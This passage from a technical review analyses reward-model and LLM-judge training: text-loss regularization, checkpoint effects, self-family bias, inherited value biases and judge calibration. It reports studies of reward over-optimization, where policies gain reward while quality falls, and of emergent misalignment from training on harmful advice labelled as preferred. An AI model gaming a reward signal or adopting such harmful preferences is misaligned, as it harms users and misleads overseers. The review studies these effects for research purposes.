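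| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Standard | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, SFT variant | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
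| 400,000 | GRM, SFT variant | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 pairs, the text loss added 1.1 points on familiar data, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. The gains were larger with 40,000 pairs, and GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the standard model trained on 400,000 on both unfamiliar sets. The DPO variants performed about as well as the SFT variant with 400,000 pairs, but with 40,000 they scored only 71.6 and 76.6 on HHH-Alignment.

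The frozen model's results only weakly support the distortion argument. If training the whole network damages the features on balance, the frozen model should do better on unfamiliar pairs. It did so only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 training pairs. It tied on MT-Bench at that size and did worse in every comparison at the larger sizes. The text loss may instead work mainly by limiting overfitting, which would also explain why it helps more when data is scarce.

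The standard model had a linear reward layer, while GRM in this table had the larger default one, which might account for part of the gain. The team also tested GRM with a linear layer on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In that test, with 400,000 pairs, the SFT loss still raised accuracy from 68.2% to 71.5% on gemma-2B and from 76.3% to 79.5% on Mistral 7B.

### An extra objective without extra instruction data

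The SFT variant imitates only the preferred answers in the preference data, so the experiment tests an extra objective and doesn't show what additional instruction data would do. Both models also started from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, so neither is free of earlier instruction training. Even when trained with the text loss, reward models still favour different values depending on which language model they started from.

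One appendix experiment replaced the preferred answers in the text loss with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, such as web pages, scientific papers and books. This is close to the ordinary-prose control needed for a fair comparison. With 400,000 pairs, the model scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench, about the same as with preferred answers, so the benefit at that size seems to come from practice at generating text of any kind. With 40,000 pairs, ordinary text gave 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 78.7% for preferred answers, though the two were level on MT-Bench.

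The weight on the text loss, $a$, mattered a lot. In another appendix experiment, which used the ordinary SFT loss and 40,000 pairs, the model scored 80.7% on HHH-Alignment at $a = 0.001$ but 72.4% at $a = 0.005$, close to the standard model's 70.3%. The best weight is small enough that the text loss only mildly restrains preference training.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices measure calibration or sycophancy, and the accuracy gains can't substitute for measuring them. (The "calibration policy" in the derivation only sets the average reward to zero.) The text loss could even have made the model more sycophantic, because where raters preferred an answer that agreed with a user's mistake, the SFT variant trains the model to write that answer as well as score it highly.

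### Over-optimization and wrong labels

A reward model is over-optimized when a language model keeps gaining reward while its answers get worse. To test for this, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, as the "gold" measure of quality. They trained the reward models under test on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They then used each tested model for best-of-N sampling on 1,000 new prompts, with up to 405 answers per prompt, and checked the highest-scoring answers with the gold model.

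With reward models built on Mistral 7B, the answers GRM selected reached an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for those the standard model selected. GRM also did better in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training even as their own scores rose, while GRM's gold score rose along with its own. These runs were a severe test because they had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. When GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts, the language model trained with GRM won 68 comparisons and lost 27 with Gemma-based reward models, and won 73 and lost 21 with Mistral-based ones.

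The team repeated the tests after flipping a random 25% of the training labels. Most of the other reward models became easier to exploit, while GRM still peaked above 1.0 without a significant decline.

These tests come closer than pairwise accuracy to how developers use reward models, but they don't measure calibration or sycophancy. The plotted scores all start from zero after normalization, and the analysis never compares score gaps with how often the higher-scoring answer is better. Random label flips are also a poor model of sycophancy in preference data, where the errors would consistently favour agreement. A loss that stops a model from memorizing random errors may do nothing to stop it from learning that bias.

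### Later tests of the same loss

Other groups have had mixed results. *GRAM* (2025), which proposes a rival reward model, added the SFT loss to standard reward models trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 76.0% to 79.7%. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, it fell from 76.1% to 72.4%, and accuracy on familiar pairs also fell, from 68.3% to 65.6%. This may be because GRM depends strongly on the weight $a$, and a weight that suits one model may not suit another.

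Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained GRM on a different preference dataset and then used prompts from Unified-Feedback. The gold score rose during PPO, but in best-of-N sampling it fell as the number of answers grew. They also found GRM's training unstable and sensitive to the weight, which they attribute to conflict between the two objectives. Gradient conflict is one possible cause, but a text loss that is too large would cause the same symptoms.

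Repeating the original recipe changes the result by a few points. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, reproduced GRM on gemma-2B with 40,000 pairs and got 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with the original 69.5%. This 3.5-point difference is more than half of the original 5.0-point gain over the standard model. Most of the difference came from the safety questions, where accuracy was 80.8% instead of 65.4%. The text loss probably helps in many settings, but a gain of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence.

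### Joint training with written critiques

*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of loss with much more informative text to train a reward model for image editing. The model is a vision-language model trained on 200,000 examples of edited images with preference labels. For each example, GPT-5 wrote a critique explaining how well the edit followed the instruction and how good it looked. The model learned to rank the images and reproduce the critiques at the same time, with $a = 0.7$. When scoring new images, it uses only the reward layer and generates no text.

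This experiment changes the data as well as the objective, because the critiques are new. They are demonstrations of judging, though, and a general instruction dataset would mostly contain demonstrations of answering. Several control runs used the same images and preference labels but different text:

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Short captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
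| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written to justify the score | 85.1 | 69.3 |
| Critiques shuffled between examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |

Captions, which describe the edit without judging it, produced about half the gain on both benchmarks. Critiques added more, even when GPT-5 hadn't seen the example's score, so the benefit doesn't depend on the text leaking the label. Copying GPT-5's judgment doesn't fully explain the gain either, because GPT-5 scored only 75.5% as a judge on EditReward-Bench, below the model trained without any text.

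The shuffled critiques lowered accuracy by 10.9 points on EditReward-Bench, but in GRM, training on web pages and books unrelated to the preference pairs helped. One possible reason is that shuffled critiques teach the model to make false statements about the image it is given, whereas the web pages and books contained no claims about the answers. The text loss may also have had more influence at $a = 0.7$ than in GRM, although the two weights are not directly comparable because the losses have different scales.

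With correct critiques, a large weight on the text loss did no harm. EditReward-Bench accuracy rose from 79.2% with no text loss to 83.2% at $a = 0.3$ and 85.1% at 0.7, then fell to 84.7% at 0.9. On MMRB2, the highest weight gave the best result, 70.9%. The ranking loss also converged faster with the text loss. Here the two objectives mostly helped each other, probably because writing a correct critique requires much of the same information as ranking the edits.

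Yang, Long and colleagues also used the model as a reward for training an image editor. The editor improved by 1.00 point on one editing benchmark and 0.50 on another, compared with 0.82 and 0.23 when trained with the reward model without text. They didn't report calibration or sycophancy. The ranking loss treats each score as uncertain, with a mean and a spread, so a calibration test would be natural.

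### The same harmful pairs under different objectives

GRM and Joint Reward Modeling each combine two losses in one model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) instead trains separate models on the same data with different losses. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

Puri and Prakash wrote 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice and labelled the harmful answer as the better one. They trained two scalar reward models on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also trained the instruction-tuned language models that those reward models were built from, using either DPO on the same pairs or SFT on the harmful answers alone. They tested all of the models on 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice, including law, careers and home safety. The table gives the percentage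 of pairs in which each model preferred the harmful answer.

| Model family and training topic | Language model before | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model before | Reward model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 0 | 87.6 |
| Llama, financial | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 0 | 97.6 |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 0 | 95.7 |

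(For the Llama reward model trained on financial advice, the paper also gives 95.5%, but its results for the eight areas average 97.6%.)

The comparison can't show that a text-generation objective protects a model against bad preference data, because more than the objective differed. Only the reward models had already trained on 26 million preference pairs. The study also measured preference differently for the two kinds of model. For a reward model it used the answer with the higher score, and for a language model the answer with the higher average log-probability per token, which also depends on how ordinary the wording is. SFT never used the sound answers. No model trained on both losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether a text loss would have kept the reward models from changing.

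The study does bear on feature distortion. Puri and Prakash measured the angle between the representations of sound and harmful answers at the last token, where the reward layer takes its input. In the Llama reward model, the angle shrank from 27.6° to about 4° or less. It shrank just as much in a control model that learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The reward layer was already trained and barely changed, so preference training can drastically change a model's features even without a new layer with random weights. Keeping a text loss during this training would directly test whether the loss preserves the features.

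As the angles shrank, the spread of the Llama model's reward scores on RewardBench 2 fell by a factor of three to six, while the two models trained on harmful pairs lost only 4.8 and 5.3 points of overall accuracy. Smaller gaps between scores imply lower confidence, so these models' confidence changed far more than their accuracy. Puri and Prakash did not compute a calibration error, so the smaller gaps could have made the confidence more or less realistic. They also wrote the prompts so that the user never stated a belief or plan, to keep sycophancy out of the experiment.

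## The same preference data on different starting models

The main experiments on the Generalizable Reward Model kept the starting checkpoint fixed. Malik and colleagues tested the effect of earlier instruction training more directly when they trained reward models for RewardBench 2, using the same preference data on checkpoints with different training histories. Instruction-tuned checkpoints produced better reward models than base models did, with the largest gain on a test related to calibration. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain instruction data caused.

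### Seven checkpoints and one preference mix

Five of the seven checkpoints are versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct version, and three checkpoints from Tulu 3, an open training recipe, released after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The other two are the base and Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B.

Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models from each checkpoint with the Bradley-Terry loss. The training data combined about 270,000 pairs from the Tulu project, which GPT-4o had labelled, with about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a collection curated for reward models. The table gives the best run for each checkpoint.

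| Starting checkpoint | Average | Safety | Math | Focus | Precise instructions | Factuality | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 64.9 | 82.7 | 61.2 | 83.2 | 36.2 | 72.0 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 68.2 | 89.8 | 57.9 | 88.9 | 38.8 | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 68.7 | 86.0 | 62.8 | 85.5 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 64.0 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 86.4 | 61.7 | 84.8 | 40.0 | 76.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 89.6 | 61.7 | 90.7 | 44.4 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
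| Qwen 7B base | 68.2 | 83.1 | 68.3 | 80.8 | 36.2 | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 79.8 | 71.6 | 81.4 | 44.4 | 74.7 | 87.6 |

In the Llama family, the average rose from 64.9 with the base model to 68.2 with Tulu SFT and 72.8 with Llama Instruct. In the Qwen family, it rose from 68.2 with the base model to 73.3 with Qwen Instruct. But Qwen Instruct scored lower than Qwen base on safety (79.8 versus 83.1), and Tulu SFT scored lower than Llama base on math (57.9 versus 61.2).

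Tulu's later stages barely changed the average score, but DPO lowered the safety score by 3.8 points and raised the math score by 4.9. Malik and colleagues say these shifts match the strengths of the language models at each stage.

### What the Ties test measures

The last column comes from 102 handwritten questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should prefer any correct answer to any wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. The Ties score combines two checks:

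1. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong answer.
2. The margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

The invented scores below show how this relates to calibration. Red and green are equally good answers, and brown is wrong. A calibrated reward model should therefore give a 50% probability that red is better than green.

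| Reward model | Red | Green | Brown | Spread of correct answers | Green's margin over brown | Checks passed | Confidence that red beats green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Both | 55% |
| B | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Only the first | 86% |
| A, with scores multiplied by ten | 30 | 28 | 10 | 2 | 18 | Both | 88% |

Model B fails the second check because it is far too confident about an arbitrary choice. But multiplying model A's scores by ten makes A even more overconfident than B about red and green, and A still passes both checks. The Ties test compares gaps only with each other, so it detects gaps that are the wrong size relative to one another, which temperature scaling cannot fix, but misses scores that are too spread out overall.

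The Ties score is a partial measure of calibration for two other reasons. It can rise only because a reward model gets better at spotting wrong answers. The questions also have known answers, so the score doesn't measure whether rankings made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

On Ties, the Llama-family scores were 54.1 for the base model, 60.6 for Tulu SFT and 76.4 for Llama Instruct. Qwen's score rose from 71.1 for the base model to 87.6 for Instruct. These gains account for much of the improvement in the averages. Without Ties, the gain in average score between base and Instruct would shrink from 7.9 points to 5.1 for Llama and from 5.1 to 2.7 for Qwen.

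Instruction tuning has the opposite effect on a language model's confidence in its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%, and using the chat format added another 2.74%. If reward models inherited this overconfidence, Instruct checkpoints would be poor starting points.

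The Ties results show no sign of such an inheritance, though they could fail to show it if it appeared as stretched scores. There is also reason to expect the two kinds of confidence to differ, because a language model's comes from its token probabilities, while a scalar reward model's comes from a new output layer that preference training fits from scratch.

No ECE figures are reported for the seven checkpoints. *RewardUQ* measured both calibration and accuracy, and concludes that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with models already tuned for reward modelling instead of generic pretrained ones. But those models have already had preference training, so their advantage is weak evidence about the effect of instruction data.

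### How much of the gain comes from instruction data

Only the step from Llama base to Tulu SFT adds demonstrations without preference training. That step raised the average by 3.3 points and Ties by 6.5. The Instruct releases of Llama and Qwen had also been through preference training before Malik and colleagues used them, so their larger gains mix the effects of demonstrations and preference training.

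Results from Tulu's later stages suggest that preference training alone doesn't explain Llama Instruct's lead. The Tulu DPO checkpoint had already been trained on the Tulu preference pairs before they were reused for reward-model training, yet it scored 64.0 on Ties, 12.4 points below Llama Instruct. Meta's recipe differs from Tulu's in its demonstrations, preference data and much else, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences matters.

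Choosing the best run from a sweep is also a problem because training settings strongly affected individual scores. With Qwen Instruct and only the Tulu pairs, a second pass over the data lowered safety from 88.0 to 78.4 and raised Ties from 47.5 to 62.4, while the average changed by only 0.3 points. The 3.3-point drop in safety from Qwen base to Qwen Instruct could therefore be due to the settings of the selected runs. With Tulu SFT and the same pairs, Ties ranged from 31.1 to 58.2 across nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes.

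Malik and colleagues also ran most of their initial sweep on Tulu SFT. This probably favoured Tulu SFT over the base model, because a checkpoint with more runs has more chances at a high score. The extra runs cannot explain why Llama Instruct beat Tulu SFT.

Llama Instruct kept that lead when the preference data changed, scoring 13 to 16 points higher than Tulu SFT on Ties with the Tulu pairs, the Skywork pairs and the two combined. Qwen Instruct's score was much less stable. It was 62.4 with the Tulu pairs, 56.0 with the Skywork pairs and 87.6 with both, so its lead over Qwen base may depend heavily on the mix.

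Model size mattered about as much as the checkpoint. Moving from the 8-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu SFT raised the Ties score from 60.6 to 83.1, and Llama Instruct led by only 5.2 points at the larger size.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained the same five Llama-family checkpoints on HelpSteer2, a different and much smaller preference dataset, and evaluated them on the original RewardBench.

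| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench 2, Tulu and Skywork pairs | Original RewardBench, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 68.2 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 68.7 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 83.2 |

In both experiments, SFT helped, and safety rose after SFT and fell after DPO. But the gain from SFT was 3.3 points in the first experiment and 11.3 in the second. The benchmarks differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but a reward model trained on less preference data would plausibly depend more on its starting checkpoint. Ahrabian and colleagues saw the largest gains on safety and on difficult chat comparisons, and suggest that SFT gives models dense exposure to similar examples.

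The post-trained checkpoints ranked differently in the second experiment. Tulu SFT came first, slightly ahead of Llama Instruct, and Tulu's later stages lowered the score. The evidence that SFT improves a reward model's accuracy is therefore fairly good, but the best point to stop post-training seems to depend on the preference data and the benchmark.

### Reward models favour their own family's answers

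The starting checkpoint can also affect which model's answers a reward model prefers. Malik and colleagues collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and scored them with their reward models. They then ranked the eight answers to each prompt and averaged each language model's ranks, because raw scores from different reward models are not comparable.

Reward models ranked answers from their own starting model or its family slightly higher than other reward models did. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in quality between the eight language models cannot explain this. The difference in rankings was statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by preference data.

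Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama Instruct did, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained base. Pretraining therefore can't fully explain the preference. The difference must come from post-training, and instruction data is a plausible cause. Training on the Tulu preference pairs, which include answers written by Tulu SFT, also strengthened the preference for Tulu's answers.

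Similar studies of judges have less consistent results. Of the 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three were close to neutral. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured judges' preference for their own answers separately from their preference for those of related models, and found no family preference in Llama or Mistral judges. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a study of four open-weight families in which judges rated answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even though they never scored their own output.

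One possible cause is familiarity. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. A reward model initialized from Llama's weights starts with Llama's estimates of which wording is likely, and preference training may not remove them.

Even a small bias toward its own model family is a calibration error in a reward model. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points to every answer from its own family. When it compares one of these answers with an equally good answer from another family, it gives a 57% probability that its own family's answer is better, when it should give 50%. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it shrinks the added 0.3 points and the gaps that reflect real differences in quality by the same factor.

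Reinforcement learning worked much less well when the reward model came from a different lineage than the model being trained. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Training with nine reward models from the Tulu lineage raised its average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on Llama Instruct raised it to only 54.5 to 56.4, despite having higher RewardBench 2 scores than any of those nine. The lean toward familiar answers might contribute to this result, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other differences between the lineages. A developer training a Tulu model would gain little from Llama Instruct's better Ties score.

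### Preferences that predate instruction tuning

Some of what a reward model inherits comes from pretraining, before any training on instruction data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each reward model score a long list of one-word answers, then ranked the words by score.

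To interpret the rankings, they used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "family"). Across 27 phrasings of the question, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

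The same split appeared in the word probabilities of both the instruction-tuned language models and their pretrained versions, so instruction tuning neither created nor erased it.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models*, by Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), measured this kind of persistence at every stage of training in OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then presented each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a bias if the model kept giving the same answer to the direct request, and called it deep if the model also kept giving that answer in the everyday situations and shallow if it did not.

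| Stage of OLMo 3 | Deep biases (% of requests) | Shallow biases (% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| After SFT | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| After all post-training | 12.6 | 38.9 |

SFT hardly changed the number of deep biases, and the deepest ones usually matched what the pretrained model already preferred. Among the SFT model's biased answers, 62% of those with the highest depth scores were also the pretrained model's top answer, compared with 21% of those with the lowest.

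Further training on varied answers removed almost the same share of deep and shallow biases, about 42% and 41%. Vo and colleagues also argue that deep biases are harder to remove, because this training cut them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but there were fewer deep biases to begin with. Changing only the system prompt did remove a smaller share of the deep biases (15%) than of the shallow ones (23%).

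Simple inheritance from the starting model also doesn't easily explain the growth in shallow biases. After SFT, OLMo 3 was much more likely to settle on one of many valid answers, which is nearly the opposite of what the Ties test rewards. Yet the reward model trained from Tulu SFT did better on Ties than the one trained from Llama base. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different language models, but it is another reason not to infer a reward model's behaviour from the text its starting checkpoint generates.

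Preference training can reduce the difference in values that reward models inherit from their starting models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct with identical data and settings, saving them at regular intervals. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the models' agency and communion rankings was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The source of the pairs made little difference, but more pairs left a smaller gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs.

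This threshold may not hold for other models. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and even the largest dataset did not close their gap with the other two families. The training method may also have helped preserve the old preferences. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and did not test full training.

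The Generalizable Reward Models that Yang, Ding and colleagues had released were trained on the largest datasets in the study, with more than 630,000 pairs and a text-generation loss for most of that data. The Llama and Gemma versions still differed strikingly on agency and communion. Christian and colleagues call it "conceivable" that the text loss preserved the difference. This is plausible because the loss can't preserve the original model's useful features while discarding its preferences.

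Their data doesn't establish this, because they had no standard reward models trained on the same 630,000 pairs. The released models also differ from theirs in training data and settings. Isolating the effect would require training Llama and Gemma reward models on one large dataset, with and without the text loss, and comparing the gaps that remain.

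## Adding general instruction data to a judge

Some developers mix general instruction data into a judge's training. This data demonstrates how to answer prompts and contains no judging. In most tests, it has barely changed how accurately the model judges and has mainly protected its other abilities. Training a judge on too narrow a range of judging data has done more damage.

### Judges trained with and without general data

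In 2024, developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory built CompassJudger-1, a judge meant to handle many kinds of evaluation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version with and without general instruction data:

| Training data | Judging average | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Judging data only | 0.693 | 0.490 |
| Judging data and general instruction data | 0.697 | 0.528 |

Judging accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 0.70 has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Both judges answered the same questions, which removes some of that noise, but one pair of training runs isn't enough to distinguish a gain this small from the effect of the random seed. The result is decent evidence that the demonstrations didn't greatly reduce accuracy, but not that they improved it.

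How to interpret the comparison also depends on whether other data replaced the general instruction data. If the developers left it out without replacing it, both judges saw the same judging data, and adding the general data did no harm. If they kept the total number of examples fixed, the judge trained without general data saw more judging data and still did no better, which would be more surprising.

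The judging average measures only accuracy, so the comparison leaves calibration and sycophancy untested.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, reused the general data from CompassJudger-1 and repeated the test on a newer judge. As before, removing the data had minimal effect on judging and mainly lowered general ability. Judging got significantly worse when they instead removed judgments that a larger model had written for labelled pairs, which they had filtered to keep only those with the right verdict. The small effect of removing the general data is expected, because CompassJudger-2 started from Qwen2.5 Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned.

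By contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, concluded from an ablation that general instruction data was essential to DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. This judge writes its own principles for each case, critiques each answer against them, and then scores each answer from 1 to 10. This is a more open-ended writing task than choosing between two answers, so general writing ability may matter more.

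An experiment with untrained judges only loosely fits this explanation. Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1% on hard chat comparisons with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with selected principles from GPT-4o. But Liu and colleagues selected those principles by checking which ones led to the right verdict, so the last figure probably overstates how much good principles help.

### More verdicts, better and worse scores

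CompassJudger-1 also varied the share of verdict-only data (preference pairs with a label and no explanation) in the mixture. As this share rose from 25% to 83%, accuracy on RewardBench increased from 0.810 to 0.834. On JudgerBench, its own benchmark, the score peaked at 0.697 with a 66% share and fell to 0.438 at 83%.

In RewardBench, the judge sees a question with two answers and has to name the better one, which is what verdict-only data trains a judge to do. JudgerBench also tests whether the judge can write a critique and give its judgment in a required format. A judge that has learned to reply with a single letter can therefore do well on RewardBench and fail much of JudgerBench.

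If the judge trained on 83% verdicts still judged as well as before whenever its output was usable, about 37% unusable outputs would explain the whole fall from 0.697 to 0.438. The judge may also have become worse at judging, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two causes. They also don't show that the verdicts themselves caused the fall. Raising the share of verdicts from 66% to 83% halved the share of everything else, from 34% to 17%, so the judge may have had too few critiques and demonstrations to learn from.

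Judges from other developers show a similar split. Zhang and colleagues tested several on RewardBench and on JudgerBenchV2, a successor to JudgerBench:

| Model | RewardBench | JudgerBenchV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, no judge training | 79.7 | 57.1 |
| CompassJudger-1 7B | 80.7 | 58.0 |
| Con-J 7B | 87.1 | 52.4 |
| RISE-Judge 7B | 88.2 | 46.1 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 91.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, no judge training | 85.6 | 63.0 |
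| RISE-Judge 32B | 92.7 | 56.4 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 92.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 93.3 | 52.4 |

Skywork-Critic, which gives verdicts without explanations, has the best RewardBench score in the table but one of the worst on JudgerBenchV2. RISE-Judge and Con-J show a similar gap even though they write explanations, so verdict-only training can't fully explain it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many judges have overfitted to RewardBench, which is old and covers few situations.

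JudgerBenchV2 has its own weaknesses. The team that built it also built CompassJudger-2, and its correct verdicts are the majority opinion of three large language models. Half of the score measures agreement on individual pairs, and the other half measures how closely the judge reproduces the overall ranking and scores of ten competing models. On individual pairs, RISE-Judge 7B agreed with the reference 70.1% of the time and CompassJudger-2 7B 78.0%, a gap of 7.9 points, compared with 14 points between their final scores. Even CompassJudger-2 32B scored slightly below the Qwen model of the same size that had not been trained as a judge.

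### Judges that behave like classifiers

An earlier study shows how far the narrowing can go. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four open judges on one another's test sets. Prometheus 13B was trained to grade single answers, and on its own test set its grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When asked to pick the better of two answers, it was right only 24.6% of the time on one test set and 29.0% on another.

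When Prometheus graded the two answers separately and the grades were compared, accuracy rose to 54.2% and 45.3%. The grades therefore still contained a fair amount of information about which answer was better, and much of the failure came from the unfamiliar format.

The other judges had similar trouble with new instructions. When told to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format and gave no reasoning. Auto-J was no better at spotting false answers to questions when its prompt asked about factual accuracy (58.3%) than with its usual prompt (59.6%). Huang and colleagues conclude that such judges have lost their general ability to follow instructions, but in their own results, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9% on pairs that test safety. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered several judges' accuracy, but it also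 lowered GPT-4's by eleven points on one test set, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of judge training.

To find out what the judges had learned, the researchers trained three models on the same judging data: a 7-billion-parameter language model that generated its verdict as text, the same language model with a new classification layer, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size. The models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively on JudgeLM's data. Their verdicts were much more similar to one another's than to GPT-4's.

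Huang and colleagues infer that a fine-tuned judge is essentially a classifier for one task. The three models' equal scores show that the ability to write added nothing on familiar test pairs, but not that the models work the same way inside, since any models fitted to the same labels will tend to agree. The failures on unfamiliar formats are better evidence for the claim. The researchers attribute these failures to training on a single task with a fixed prompt, but they didn't train a judge on more varied data to test this explanation. The CompassJudger experiments come closer to testing it.

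Learning to write may make a model a worse judge. On the adversarial sets of LLMBar, a benchmark with pairs in which the worse answer looks better, the four judges chose correctly between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, where a coin flip would get 50%. The DeBERTa classifier, which doesn't generate text, beat all four on every adversarial set. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce fluent, wordy answers may also come to prefer them. This is plausible, but DeBERTa also differs in size and architecture, and it still did worse than a coin flip on three of the four sets. GPT-4 had surely learned to write fluently too, and it did far better than the four judges, scoring 64% to 77%.

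### What a narrow judge's confidence is worth

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a judge's confidence can separate reliable verdicts from doubtful ones. They measured confidence by the average entropy of the output:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the output and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, $H$ is close to zero. When it spreads the probability over many tokens, $H$ is large.

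They split each test set into halves by this measure and scored the judge on the more confident half:

| Judge | Test set | Random half | More confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | JudgeLM's | 80.4 | 89.4 |
| JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM's | 67.5 | 78.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | JudgeLM's | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Auto-J 13B | PandaLM's | 71.5 | 80.2 |

JudgeLM's confidence was informative even on another judge's test set, where JudgeLM was much less accurate. Sending the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. This test used a version of the confidence measure that subtracts the entropy of the model before judge training.

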